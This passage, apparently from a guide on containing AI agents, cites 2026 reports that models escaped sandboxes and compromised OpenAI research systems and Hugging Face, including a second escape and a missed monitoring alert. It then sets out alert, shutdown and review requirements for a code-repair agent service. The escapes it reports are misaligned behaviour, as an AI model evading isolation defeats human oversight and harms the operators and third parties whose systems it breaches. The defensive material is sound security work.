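According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cybersecurity tests should now run without internet access by default, and someone should verify the setup before each one. A monitoring system can block an escape attempt before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to refuse all outbound traffic by default. It says its pre-release tests of the models' behaviour gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it has since added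 tests for it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models got around controls that should have isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand, which illustrates that a clean result covers only what the testers thought to try.

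Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused some model runs in its research clusters. Its new controls are meant to prevent a single compromised workload or service from opening a way to the internet by itself. It is also using models to attack its own boundaries continuously, including after a sandbox goes into use. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reports that agents got out of a sandbox again in September, despite the first improvements.

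Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July. The staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI now expects people who respond to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

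For the code-repair service, 30 minutes is too long. By then, every agent running at the time of the alert would have finished, and the company would have started another 600. As soon as a severe alert fires, the starter programs should stop creating agents of the affected type, and the gateway should reject that type's calls until a person has investigated the alert. A false alarm would then delay some repairs, but that is acceptable for a service that nobody watches.

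### Evidence to ask for before approval

A reviewer who has to decide whether a deployment is ready should ask for:

- **Test results:** all 15 checks, from agents that the normal starters created, dated after the last change to the rules, network software or model.
- **The sample:** how many starts the company tested for each agent type, on which machines and at what hours.
- **Shutdown:** proof that the gateway refuses a deleted agent's credential, and that the next holder of its address gets only its own group's access.
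- **Reasons for access:** an owner's explanation for each allowed destination, including the worst thing an agent could do there without breaking a rule.
- **A trace:** one deleted agent, chosen by the reviewer, followed from a refused packet to the request or ticket behind it.
- **A live alarm:** a forbidden connection made while the reviewer watches, with the time the alert took to arrive and the name of the person or program that stops the agents.
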